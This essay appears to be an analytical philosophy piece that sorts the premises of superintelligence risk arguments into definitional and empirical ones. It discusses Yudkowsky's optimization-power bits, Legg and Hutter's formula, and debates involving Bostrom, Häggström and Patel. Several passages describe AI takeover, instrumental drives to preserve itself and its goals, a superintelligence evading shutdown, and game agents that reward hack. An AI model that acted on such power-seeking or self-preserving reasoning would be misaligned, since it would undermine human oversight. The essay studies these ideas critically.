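# Which premises of superintelligence risk arguments stay empirical when intelligence means optimization power

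## The argument and the definition it uses

A superintelligence is an artificial system far more intelligent than humans in nearly all domains that matter. A family of arguments holds that building one could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many of these arguments define intelligence as the power to steer the world toward chosen outcomes. That definition settles at most one step, the inference that a system better at steering the world will get its way. Four questions remain empirical: whether current methods can build such a system, whether ability carries over between domains, whether more thinking keeps increasing control, and what the system would aim at.

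The argument for superintelligence risk reached a wide public through *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Critics say that defining intelligence as optimization power builds hidden claims about power into the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the definition as a label, and in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, they write that "Words are just words." To judge between the two sides, we need to list the argument's steps.

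### The five premises

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) squeezes the argument into about a sentence. Superintelligent systems may have preferences that conflict with the existence of humans, may therefore decide to end it, and "given their superior intelligence, they will have the power to do so". That version starts from a superintelligence that already exists. From the beginning, the argument needs five premises:

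- Construction premise: current AI methods, or close successors, can produce a superintelligence.
- Transfer premise: systems that excel in some domains will also excel in the others that matter for control of the future.
- Returns premise: added thinking keeps producing large added control over outcomes, even against physical limits and human resistance.
- Goals premise: such a system would pursue goals that conflict with human survival or control.
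- Outcome premise: a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours would get its way.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015), which rejects Bostrom's conclusion, divides the argument differently, restating his case as numbered propositions. The first, a strong form of the outcome premise, is that a system sufficiently more intelligent than its rivals will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological lead large enough for world domination, and will determine the fate of the world. Another matches the goals premise, and most of the rest concern how fast a machine could raise its own intelligence, which bears on the construction and returns premises. None matches the transfer premise, which Bostrom doesn't need because his definition of superintelligence already requires excellence in virtually all domains. Whether skill spreads across domains therefore becomes part of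 the question of whether anyone can build a superintelligence.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring an argument for catastrophe to identify a mechanism, explain how deployment lets that mechanism have large effects, and establish why the relevant safeguards would fail. The outcome premise must meet most of these requirements, because a system achieves its goals only if somebody has put it where it can act and the safeguards have failed.

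The goals premise relies on two theses that Bostrom (2012) set out and briefly defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals unaltered, because these help achieve almost any goal. Neither thesis fully establishes the premise. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not make any particular goal easy to instil in practice. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that the classic arguments draw on a strong version of the convergence thesis.

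### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gives the definition a fairly exact form using an agent's preference ordering and a space of possible outcomes. The preference ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best by the agent's own standards. The outcome space needs some measure of its size, which for a finite list can be the number of outcomes.

Take the outcome that the agent actually brought about. Count it together with every other outcome that the agent ranks at least as high. Divide that count by the number of all possible outcomes. The resulting share is the chance that a random draw would have done as well, and a small share means that the agent hit a small target. Finally, take minus the logarithm of the share in base 2, which turns it into a number of bits:

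$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one achieved}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

Suppose there are 1,048,576 equally likely outcomes and the agent brings about the one it likes best. The share of outcomes at least as good is 1 in 1,048,576, which is one half to the twentieth power, so the agent has exercised 20 bits of optimization power. Making a fair coin land as specified twenty times in a row would also take 20 bits. If the agent managed only its second choice, the share would double and the score would drop to 19 bits. The worst outcome scores zero, because every outcome is at least as good. The measure uses a logarithm because the shares for real targets are extremely small. A share of one in a trillion is only about 40 bits, and Yudkowsky observes that a trillion random shufflings of a book's letters would come nowhere near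 producing a play as good as Shakespeare's.

The measure takes an agent's preference ordering as an input and places no limits on what it contains. An agent that gets its first choice out of about a million possible outcomes scores 20 bits whether that choice is a cure for malaria or a planet of paperclips. The measure therefore gives no evidence for or against the premise about goals.

The baseline is harder to specify. The example treats all outcomes as equally likely, but in the world some are much more likely than others even before anyone acts. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. If the agent's favourite outcome had one chance in four of happening anyway, achieving it counts as 2 bits of optimisation, however many alternatives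 there were. A commenter on that post argued that finding the correct default is the entire problem, using the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. That may overstate the difficulty, but measuring an agent's power with this definition does require knowing a good deal about how the world would go without the agent.

The measure also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same fraction of a bit whether it was nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The bits also score an outcome, which may be partly due to luck. To score an action, the post averages the bits over all the outcomes the action might lead to, which requires the probabilities of those outcomes. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems. He offers it as an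 ideal standard, much as statisticians use perfect probabilistic reasoning as a standard without ever carrying it out in full.

### Breadth and resources

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adjusts the count of bits of optimization power for efficiency and for breadth across domains. A chess program can score many bits on the chessboard and none anywhere else, and he did not want to call that intelligence. When a commenter asked how his measure differed from wealth and power, he answered that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain.

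"Cross-domain" refers to breadth. In Yudkowsky's illustration, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work, while a human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" refers to the resources used. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) compares two agents that steer equally well and judges that the one using far fewer resources is optimizing more intelligently. This leads to a working definition of intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used. Natural selection is broad, since it designed both the bee and the beaver, but it scores poorly on this definition because it needs millions of live trials.

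When intelligence is measured as optimization power divided by resources, the more intelligent system may be the less dangerous one. Suppose one system achieves 20 bits of optimization with one unit of computing and another achieves 30 bits with ten units. The first is far more intelligent by this ratio, at 20 against 3, but the second hit a target about a thousand times smaller, and people with something to lose should worry about the second. "The more intelligent party gets its way" can therefore be true by definition only if intelligence means raw optimization power. Under the efficiency definition, the claim also depends on how many resources each party has.

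### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later senior researchers at Google DeepMind, had published a formal definition the year before. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from a sentence in plain English: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." MIRI treats this as the same idea as optimization power. Legg and Hutter, though, wanted no division by resources, and called the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". Their formula is

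$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

and its symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and yields its next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule (possibly with chance in it) that answers each action with an observation and a reward. The agent's goal is to collect reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
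- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight on that environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, with a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its expected rewards over every environment in $E$.

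If the shortest description of one environment is 3 bits long and that of another is 5 bits, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that is expected to earn 0.9 of the available reward in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the more complex one scores about 0.116. An agent that is expected to earn 0.2 in the simpler environment and the maximum of 1 in the more complex one scores only about 0.056. This weighting is why Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, scores very low in Legg and Hutter's discussion. It scores below a crude program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and mostly repeats that action, because such a program earns a little reward in almost every environment.

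Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want the score to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the formula. The weights also affect the risk argument, because an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe can add at most $2^{-1000}$ to the score, a negligible amount. An economy full of people, police and competing machines presumably takes many more bits to describe. An agent could therefore score very high and still fail in the one environment that the risk argument is about, so evidence that it would succeed there has to come from somewhere else.

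Nobody can compute the score exactly either, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the formula as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and develops an approximation.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples bears on the outcome premise. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks of each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. After a dozen rounds any sensible player has learned to answer yes, but in the thirteenth round that answer gets the player shot. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because they judge an agent by the success one should expect from its choices, given what it knows. A less intelligent player who answered no would have survived. An agent that is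 intelligent in this sense succeeds on average, but it isn't guaranteed to win any particular contest, including one with humanity.

In a leading theorem about power-seeking, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* examines at length, "power" means an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. Legg and Hutter define intelligence in nearly the same words.

### Bostrom's definition, and his other "optimization power"

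Bostrom defines a superintelligence, in the wording that Benthall quotes, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Benthall calls this definition "provocative but fuzzy". The later *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three different notions of intelligence in Bostrom's book. The first is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, the second is a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness, and the third is skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Bostrom also used the word "intelligence" in this third sense in 2012.

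All three are about cognition, despite their inconsistencies. A superb strategist locked in a cell with no visitors has lost none of her cognitive performance, but she controls very little outside the cell. On Bostrom's definition, the outcome premise therefore needs an argument that superior thinking leads to superior control, which his claim about decisive strategic advantage is meant to supply. Yudkowsky's entry on the term, *Superintelligent*, is closer to Bostrom's definition than one might expect. It requires performance that is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, across all cognitive domains. The phrase "at least optimal" covers games like noughts and crosses, where no amount of intelligence can beat a careful human.

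Bostrom also uses the phrase "optimization power", for something else entirely. In his model of how fast a machine might improve, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of that chapter, sets out, the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $t$ is time, $O$ is the effort that its engineers or the system itself put into making it smarter, and $R$ is its recalcitrance, meaning how hard it is to improve. $O$ is an input, for which Bostrom gives no units, whereas Yudkowsky's bits measure a result. In discussions of takeoff speed, "optimization power" usually means "effort". A large $O$ doesn't guarantee a runaway. Benthall works through the case where effort grows in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially,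 but if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly. The outcome depends on how hard each further improvement is to find.

### True by definition, and empirical

A claim is true by definition when denying it contradicts the meaning given to its words. It is empirical when it could be false however the words are defined, so that only evidence about the world can support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) illustrates the difference with pediatricians. It is true by definition that all pediatricians are doctors, but the claim that they are all rich needs evidence about their wealth.

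The logician Gottlob Frege's test is to replace a term with its definition. If we replace "pediatricians" with "doctors who specialize in children", "All pediatricians are doctors" becomes a truth of logic, while "All pediatricians are rich" remains an empirical claim. In the risk argument, we can replace "superintelligence" with "a system far better than humans at bringing about whatever it prefers". The outcome premise then says that a system far better than we are at getting its way would get its way against us, which is close to a truism, though not quite one, for the reason shown by the game with the $10 notes. The construction premise becomes "current methods can produce a system far better than humans at bringing about whatever it prefers", which a person can deny without contradiction.

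Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that a boundary between the two kinds of statement "simply has not been drawn", though he allowed one clear case, a new expression introduced purely as an abbreviation. "Optimization power", counted in bits, comes close to that, but "intelligence" is an old word, and people who hear it will think of exam results and clever friends however an author defines it.

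## The view that the definition is only a label

Authors who define intelligence as optimization power deny that the definition supports their conclusions. They reply that "intelligence" is just a short word for a kind of work, and that a reader who dislikes the word can replace it without changing any claim about the future.

### Engines, prediction and steering

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares defining intelligence to defining an engine. A physicist might point to a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel as examples, and a rock as a non-example, or might define an engine as anything that turns non-mechanical energy into motion. A list of parts wouldn't help, because rockets and hamsters have almost no parts in common. The supplement likewise defines intelligence by the work it does. The stock market predicts short-term share prices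 better than almost any individual can, and the chess program Stockfish steers a chessboard towards checkmate, though neither is built like a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares have "no problem" with other definitions in other contexts, and ask only that readers of the book take "artificial intelligence" to mean "artificial prediction and steering", not book smarts or consciousness.

The comparison with engines supports the label view more strongly than they say. We can't tell how powerful something is just from knowing that it is an engine, and no definition of "engine" could show that a rocket will reach the Moon. If "intelligence" works like "engine", we can't forecast anything from the word alone.

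Prediction has an objective standard, and the supplement shows how to find it. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue. A designer could reward it in proportion to the number it gives the right answer, but with no limit on the numbers it would learn to give every answer an enormous one. If the numbers must add up to 100%, it learns to put all 100% on the likeliest answer. That earns 0.8 on average, while an honest report earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second product.) The remedy is to score the AI by the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the truth. If it reports a probability $q$ for blue, its average score is

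$$S(q) = 0.8\,\log_2 q + 0.2\,\log_2(1-q)$$

and this is highest at $q = 0.8$, the honest report. Honesty scores −0.72 on average, a report of 50% scores −1, and a report of 99% scores −1.34. A report of 100% risks an infinitely bad score. Other rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total however one splits up a question. If half of all blue days are dry, "blue and dry" has a probability of 40%, and its logarithm, −1.32, is the sum of −0.32 for "blue" and −1 for "dry, given blue".

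Two minds with the same information will therefore tend to agree more as they get better at predicting, because they check their predictions against the same world. Yudkowsky and Soares write that better predictors concentrate their expectations on the truth "almost by definition". That appeal to a definition is harmless, because being better at prediction does mean giving more probability to what happens, and this implies nothing about danger.

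Steering has no such common standard, because the destination is a free choice. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, a pineapple pizza is a failure by Alice's standard and a success by Bob's. Two opposing generals can be equally skilled even though they want opposite outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares support the point with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which they take to show, roughly, that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function, a set of numbers for how much it values each outcome. Strictly, the theorem takes the probabilities as given and derives only the utility function. The probabilities can be checked against what happens, but the theorem doesn't favour one utility function over another. Some steering skills are still general. For example, an instructor can teach driving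 without knowing where the pupil wants to go. Steering skill becomes measurable once somebody chooses the destination, which is why the count in bits needs a preference ordering as an input.

Yudkowsky and Soares further conclude that more data and computing power may correct an AI's false predictions without improving its goals. They also conclude that nobody can avoid this problem by building a machine that only predicts, because good prediction takes planning. For example, a physicist who discovers halfway through an experiment that it needs stronger magnets has to change course. Both conclusions are claims about how machines learn and work, and the definition of intelligence doesn't prove either of them.

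### A working definition, and a measure of results

Some experts refuse to discuss human-level AI until somebody defines it. Pat Hayes, a past president of the main American AI society, declined to predict its date because he didn't accept the notion as meaningful. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, responded to this attitude in *What is Intelligence?* (2013) by arguing that precision usually comes at the end of research. Mathematicians worked with numbers for millennia before twentieth-century set theory properly defined them. People have talked about self-driving cars since the 1930s, and the cars have kept improving without agreement on what counts as one. For example, people haven't settled whether the term covers a car that follows a buried cable, or the Navlab car that drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States in 1995.

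The car example gives Muehlhauser's view only limited support. As he notes, engineers could manage without a definition because they could measure accident rates and the share of each trip that a car drove unaided. He concedes that in general AI it is hard to know how much any measured advance contributes to the final goal. Also, no important forecast depended on whether the car with the cable counted as self-driving, whereas the outcome premise can be close to a truism or a bold prediction, depending on the definition of intelligence used.

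His working definition is based on performance and leaves out inner features such as consciousness. Whether an AI can replace human workers, or improve itself without help, depends on how well it performs. A measure of performance can also put an insect, a thermostat and Einstein on one scale.

Yudkowsky had reached a similar position in 2008. He rejected rating an AI by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth because those are resources it uses, and a system that needs more of them for the same result is worse. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) argues against measuring resemblance to humans. It compares the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a person, to a rule that anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, which is true but doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane. It compares an IQ test for machines to a "Fly-Q" test that the Wright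 brothers had standardized on the average pigeon. Yudkowsky also didn't want to measure skill at a single game, because in real life a player can break the rules and take the opponent's queen off the board, which he counts as creative.

His last criterion, which looks more suspicious, is that the definition should give a very high score to something that can build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, but not to something that couldn't build a wooden wagon. This criterion only affects what we would call a machine that had built a Dyson sphere. It gives no reason to expect such a machine, even if Yudkowsky fitted his definition to just the feats that the risk argument needs, as a critic could complain.

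A label can fit badly without being false. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave a good example by comparing two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. The first task requires that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings qualify (all zeros and all ones), so success scores 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. The second task is to produce a music file that sounds nice. Vastly more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although writing a song is clearly harder than printing zeros. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we immediately see a short program that solves it, and that someone guessing blindly would find it harder than the second. His reply is fair, but it means that the number of bits is a poor guide to how much thinking a task requires.

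The economist Robin Hanson also objected to the division by resources, and Yudkowsky conceded that it was "handwaving". Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds can't be ranked. This weakens any argument that depends on how much more intelligent one system is than another, but it does not refute any premise about risk.

### Dropping the word

Muehlhauser states the label view most plainly in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* (2011), named after the party game in which players must describe a word without using it. Two people who argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it may agree about everything that happens in the forest, but use "sound" differently. One means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience in somebody's head, so their dispute ends when they drop the word. Muehlhauser proposes replacing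 "intelligence" with "efficient cross-domain optimization" in the same way. After that, he holds, nobody's preferred definition of intelligence can affect anything he says. The replacement can also be used to test a claim, because a claim that loses its support without the word was relying on it.

Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) replaces "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer" to avoid comforting associations. People connect intelligence with being careful and reliable, and with not being dishonest, so they may expect a superintelligent machine to be modest or open to moral argument. They have no such reason to expect this of a machine described only as very good at achieving its goals.

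*General purpose intelligence*, a draft defence of the orthogonality thesis, compares two claims about what it treats as the same kind of system. The claim that all rational beings of human design would follow the same morality sounds plausible, while the claim that all "superefficient algorithms" of human design would accomplish the same task sounds ridiculous. The draft argues that the associations of the first wording make the claim seem more plausible than it is. This is a good point, but the new words have associations too. "Superoptimizer" suggests success at least as strongly as "intelligent" suggests good character, so replacing one word with the other could remove one bias and add another.

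### Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) gives the fullest defence of the instrumental definition. His paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, is a reply to Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). Müller and Cannon hold that the argument for existential risk from AI needs general intelligence for a machine to escape human control, but merely instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching given goals, for the machine's intelligence to be compatible with any goal.

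Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he counts all intelligence, including moral reasoning, as instrumental. An AI that cares only about winning at the board game Go could work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, but this wouldn't change its plans.

Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a superintelligence might keep pursuing a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, able to reflect but never do so, reflect without revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. Häggström rules out the first and last by definition. A superintelligence far exceeds humans in virtually all domains, so it can reflect on goals if we can. And a goal is what an AI acts to achieve, so an AI that ignored its new goal wouldn't have that goal. Both moves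 are fair to his opponents, since each gives up a way in which the machine might have stayed dangerous. But the first relies on Bostrom's broad definition of superintelligence, even though Häggström argues in the same paper that the instrumental definition is enough.

Häggström concludes that a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goals, and in special cases would have very good reason to, but he leaves open how often. Humans seem to do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do it even more, but he calls that extrapolating wildly and thinks the answer may depend on the design. He argues that it would rarely revise those goals. A machine whose final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips can judge a proposed new goal only by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, and it will nearly always find that keeping its current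 goal produces more. The exceptions are unusual cases. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promise $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclip maximization as its goal. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. This reply depends on the definition, which rules out every possible counterexample to the claim that a paperclip maximizer keeps its goal. But it leaves open whether anyone could build a paperclip maximizer in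 that strict sense.

Häggström admits that the answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. The assumption would be false if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but can't rule it out, so he lowers his estimate of the risk, though not to zero.

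In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung treats the dispute over goals as one that evidence can inform. He argues that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that a system can't learn certain abilities unless it has particular goals. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, is some evidence against this, because researchers can train systems to excel at earning more or less any reward. Some game-playing programs have collected points by circling endlessly instead of playing as their designers intended. Dung doesn't claim that this settles the matter for a machine that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks, and video games are only a small sample of those tasks.

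Häggström gives far less space to the other half of the argument, the machine's power to carry out its plans. He writes that enough instrumental intelligence is just what an AI needs to turn the world into paperclips, "because achieving goals is exactly what instrumental intelligence is defined to be good at". That claim depends on the word "enough". If a goal is achievable, some level of goal-achieving ability would achieve it, but the definition doesn't determine how high that level is or whether any machine could reach it. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, maintains that instrumental intelligence is not sufficient for existential risk, a claim that a definition can't refute.

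### When a definition stands in for evidence

A stipulated definition can't be false, but the people who make one can slip into treating it as a discovery. Yudkowsky and LessWrong, the forum that grew up around his writings, both warn against this. *Arguing By Definition*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, holds that we can learn about the world only from observations, not from defining a word. Yudkowsky's essay *Arguing “By Definition”* gives the example of Socrates and the hemlock. Humans are vulnerable to hemlock, so we expect Socrates to die if he drinks it. Then somebody reports having seen him with herbalists, apparently preparing an antidote. Anyone who replies that Socrates is human and humans are mortal by definition ignores that report. Yudkowsky observes that people say “by definition” exactly when someone has raised a specific doubt that they would rather not deal with.

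One sentence in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, comes close to this. They are answering the doubt that an AI would still have to wait for slow experiments, however fast it thought. They describe several ways around the delay, then add that a superhuman reasoner considers alternative pathways and is adept at finding them, because "that's what intelligence is all about".

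The sentence is acceptable as a definition. We wouldn't call a machine a "superhuman reasoner" if it missed quicker routes that a clever human could see. But a reasoner is no less intelligent for failing to find a route that doesn't exist. If a drug takes five years to show its side effects and no earlier sign predicts them, even the best possible reasoner has to wait five years to learn what they are.

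Read as a forecast, the sentence means that quicker routes exist for most of the experiments that matter, and that the machines people actually build will find them. Supporting this would take at least two kinds of evidence: cases where abler researchers found a reliable substitute for a slow test that others also faced, and an estimate of how often no substitute exists. Yudkowsky and Soares do offer "a little practical evidence" straight afterwards. They point out that software engineers experiment constantly because changes are cheap, while the builders of space probes plan carefully and pack in as many instruments as they can because launches are expensive. This shows that people adapt to the cost of testing, but it doesn't compare better thinkers with worse ones or show that careful planning makes up for the tests the builders couldn't run.

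The slip is minor because the page's argument doesn't depend on the sentence. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude only that the need for data may limit an AI much less than intuition suggests. Their examples have to support this claim about degree.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar move with more at stake. It considers whether humans could still stop a superintelligence after building it, for example by withholding resources or shutting it down, and replies that this underestimates what a superintelligence can do. It infers from skills such as persuasion and manipulation that the machine would probably find ways to get resources without human help. The word "probably" makes this an empirical claim. Whether it is true depends not only on the machine's skills but also on who controls the resources and how well they guard them, which we can't learn from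 any description of the machine.

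## The view that the definition hides claims about power

Critics of the definition think it presents a conclusion about power as a fact about minds. They object, first, that money and armies count as intelligence if intelligence is defined by getting what one wants. Second, they say the risk argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" from one premise to the next. Third, they say the word summarizes many abilities, and that people then treat the summary as a single thing with effects of its own.

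These charges would weaken an argument to different degrees. An argument is invalid if its premises could all be true while its conclusion is false, which can happen when a term changes meaning partway through. A premise is empty if it only repeats a definition. An argument with neither fault can still fail because nobody has supported one of its premises.

### Wealth and authority

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the post that introduced the count in bits, pointed out that wealth and power also let people reach goals that looked unlikely beforehand, which raises the question of what sets intelligence apart. The commenter was almost certainly the economist Robin Hanson, because Yudkowsky addressed his reply to "Robin" and Hanson also commented on *Optimization* (2008), an earlier post in Yudkowsky's series.

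Suppose a billionaire wants a glass house on a particular cliff. Hardly any of the ways that cliff might look in five years include the house, so she scores many bits of optimization power when it is built, though she only paid for it. Another commenter replied that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when somebody buys an iPhone that smart engineers designed. That is a fair description of what the money does, but the measure credits the buyer with a result that came from the engineers' intelligence.

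Some definitions based on success fail to exclude things that don't think. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* objects that if success in almost all environments were enough, a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent. Counting bits against a default excludes the rock, which scores about zero because it would have behaved like a rock anyway. The billionaire still gets a high score, because her house would be improbable without her money.

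Yudkowsky answered the next day by dividing optimization power by the resources used. If the billionaire spent ten million dollars and a neighbour got an equally good house for one million, the neighbour did ten times better per dollar. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a summary of that post, also allows dividing by the prior optimization that went into the system. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) uses "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, including with technology. Under these definitions, somebody who swaps a spade for a bulldozer gains techne but not intelligence.

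Dividing optimization power by resources works for money, which people can count and use up. It works less well for authority, because a president who gives an order doesn't have less authority afterwards and may have more. A system with the better ratio can also still lose to one with more resources, so anyone making the risk argument has to show that the machine would get enough of them.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revived the objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). He had told somebody that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel decided that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition "Stalin was the most intelligent person who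 ever lived." We could instead define intelligence as the ability to handle abstract concepts and rotate shapes, but the most powerful people don't have the most of that ability, and Patel suspects that height may correlate more closely with extreme power.

Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate, and his brain in isolation has little to do with it. Patel thinks games like Diplomacy and Go mislead us about power because their designers built them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. In 2008, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a related point by placing games on a spectrum of how much intelligence helps, from not at all in fair roulette to slightly in blackjack to enormously in chess and Go. The outcome premise holds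 only if a struggle between humanity and a machine would be fairly close to the chess end.

The Stalin example is weaker than it looks. Legg and Hutter define intelligence in almost the same words as Patel, but their formula holds the agent fixed and varies the environment. The Communist Party and the secret police belong to Stalin's environment. To score well, he would also have to do well as a shopkeeper, a castaway and a prisoner, and his career doesn't show that he would have outdone everyone else in all those positions. So this version of the definition separates a mind from the office it holds. For the same reason, we can't infer from a high score how a machine would do in our world, where people start out in control of the police, the courts and the money.

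If Patel is right, the outcome premise is empty, because it amounts to the claim that a system more powerful than humanity would overpower humanity. The rest of the argument would survive, but the construction premise would be much harder to support. Developers would have to build something with political and economic power, and skill at hard intellectual problems might not be enough. Patel doubts that they are on course to do so. He observes that AI systems are getting smarter through training on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks this kind of improvement isn't strongly correlated with power. Evidence could show that this last claim is wrong.

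Patel doesn't deny that an AI could seek power, and he accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he thinks intelligence helps groups more than individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but the many people like him in Britain contributed to its global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", with no single AI outthinking the world. This should give little comfort to people who worry about losing control, because humans could lose it to such firms even if no single machine is a brilliant schemer.

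A reader of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that groups of AIs might work differently from groups of humans. Humans need different people for planning, physical work and leadership, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. Thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI might not need to divide up roles this way. The reader adds that one system could in principle combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. If so, the gap Patel sees between technical skill and power would narrow, but a possibility in principle adds little support for the transfer premise.

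### Two senses of one word

Müller and Cannon don't attack either premise of the risk argument taken by itself. They think that both are true under the right interpretation, and that the trouble starts when somebody puts them together. The argument as they reconstruct it is short:

- Singularity claim: people could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and humans would be unable to control it.
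- Orthogonality thesis: a system could combine any degree of intelligence with any goal.
- Conclusion: superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

The singularity claim combines the construction, transfer and returns premises with part of the outcome premise in one sentence. The orthogonality thesis forms part of the goals premise.

Müller and Cannon argue that the singularity claim is plausible only if intelligence means *general* intelligence, the kind that humans have. Superintelligence is then a greater degree of that intelligence, as in Bostrom's definition. The orthogonality thesis, they argue, is plausible only if intelligence means *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. Bostrom describes intelligence this way when he defends the thesis, and Legg and Hutter's formula belongs to the same tradition. So does most of decision theory, in which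 a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility and takes the utilities as given. In the purest models of this kind, becoming more intelligent means collecting more reward in more environments, and the agent cannot revise what it finds rewarding.

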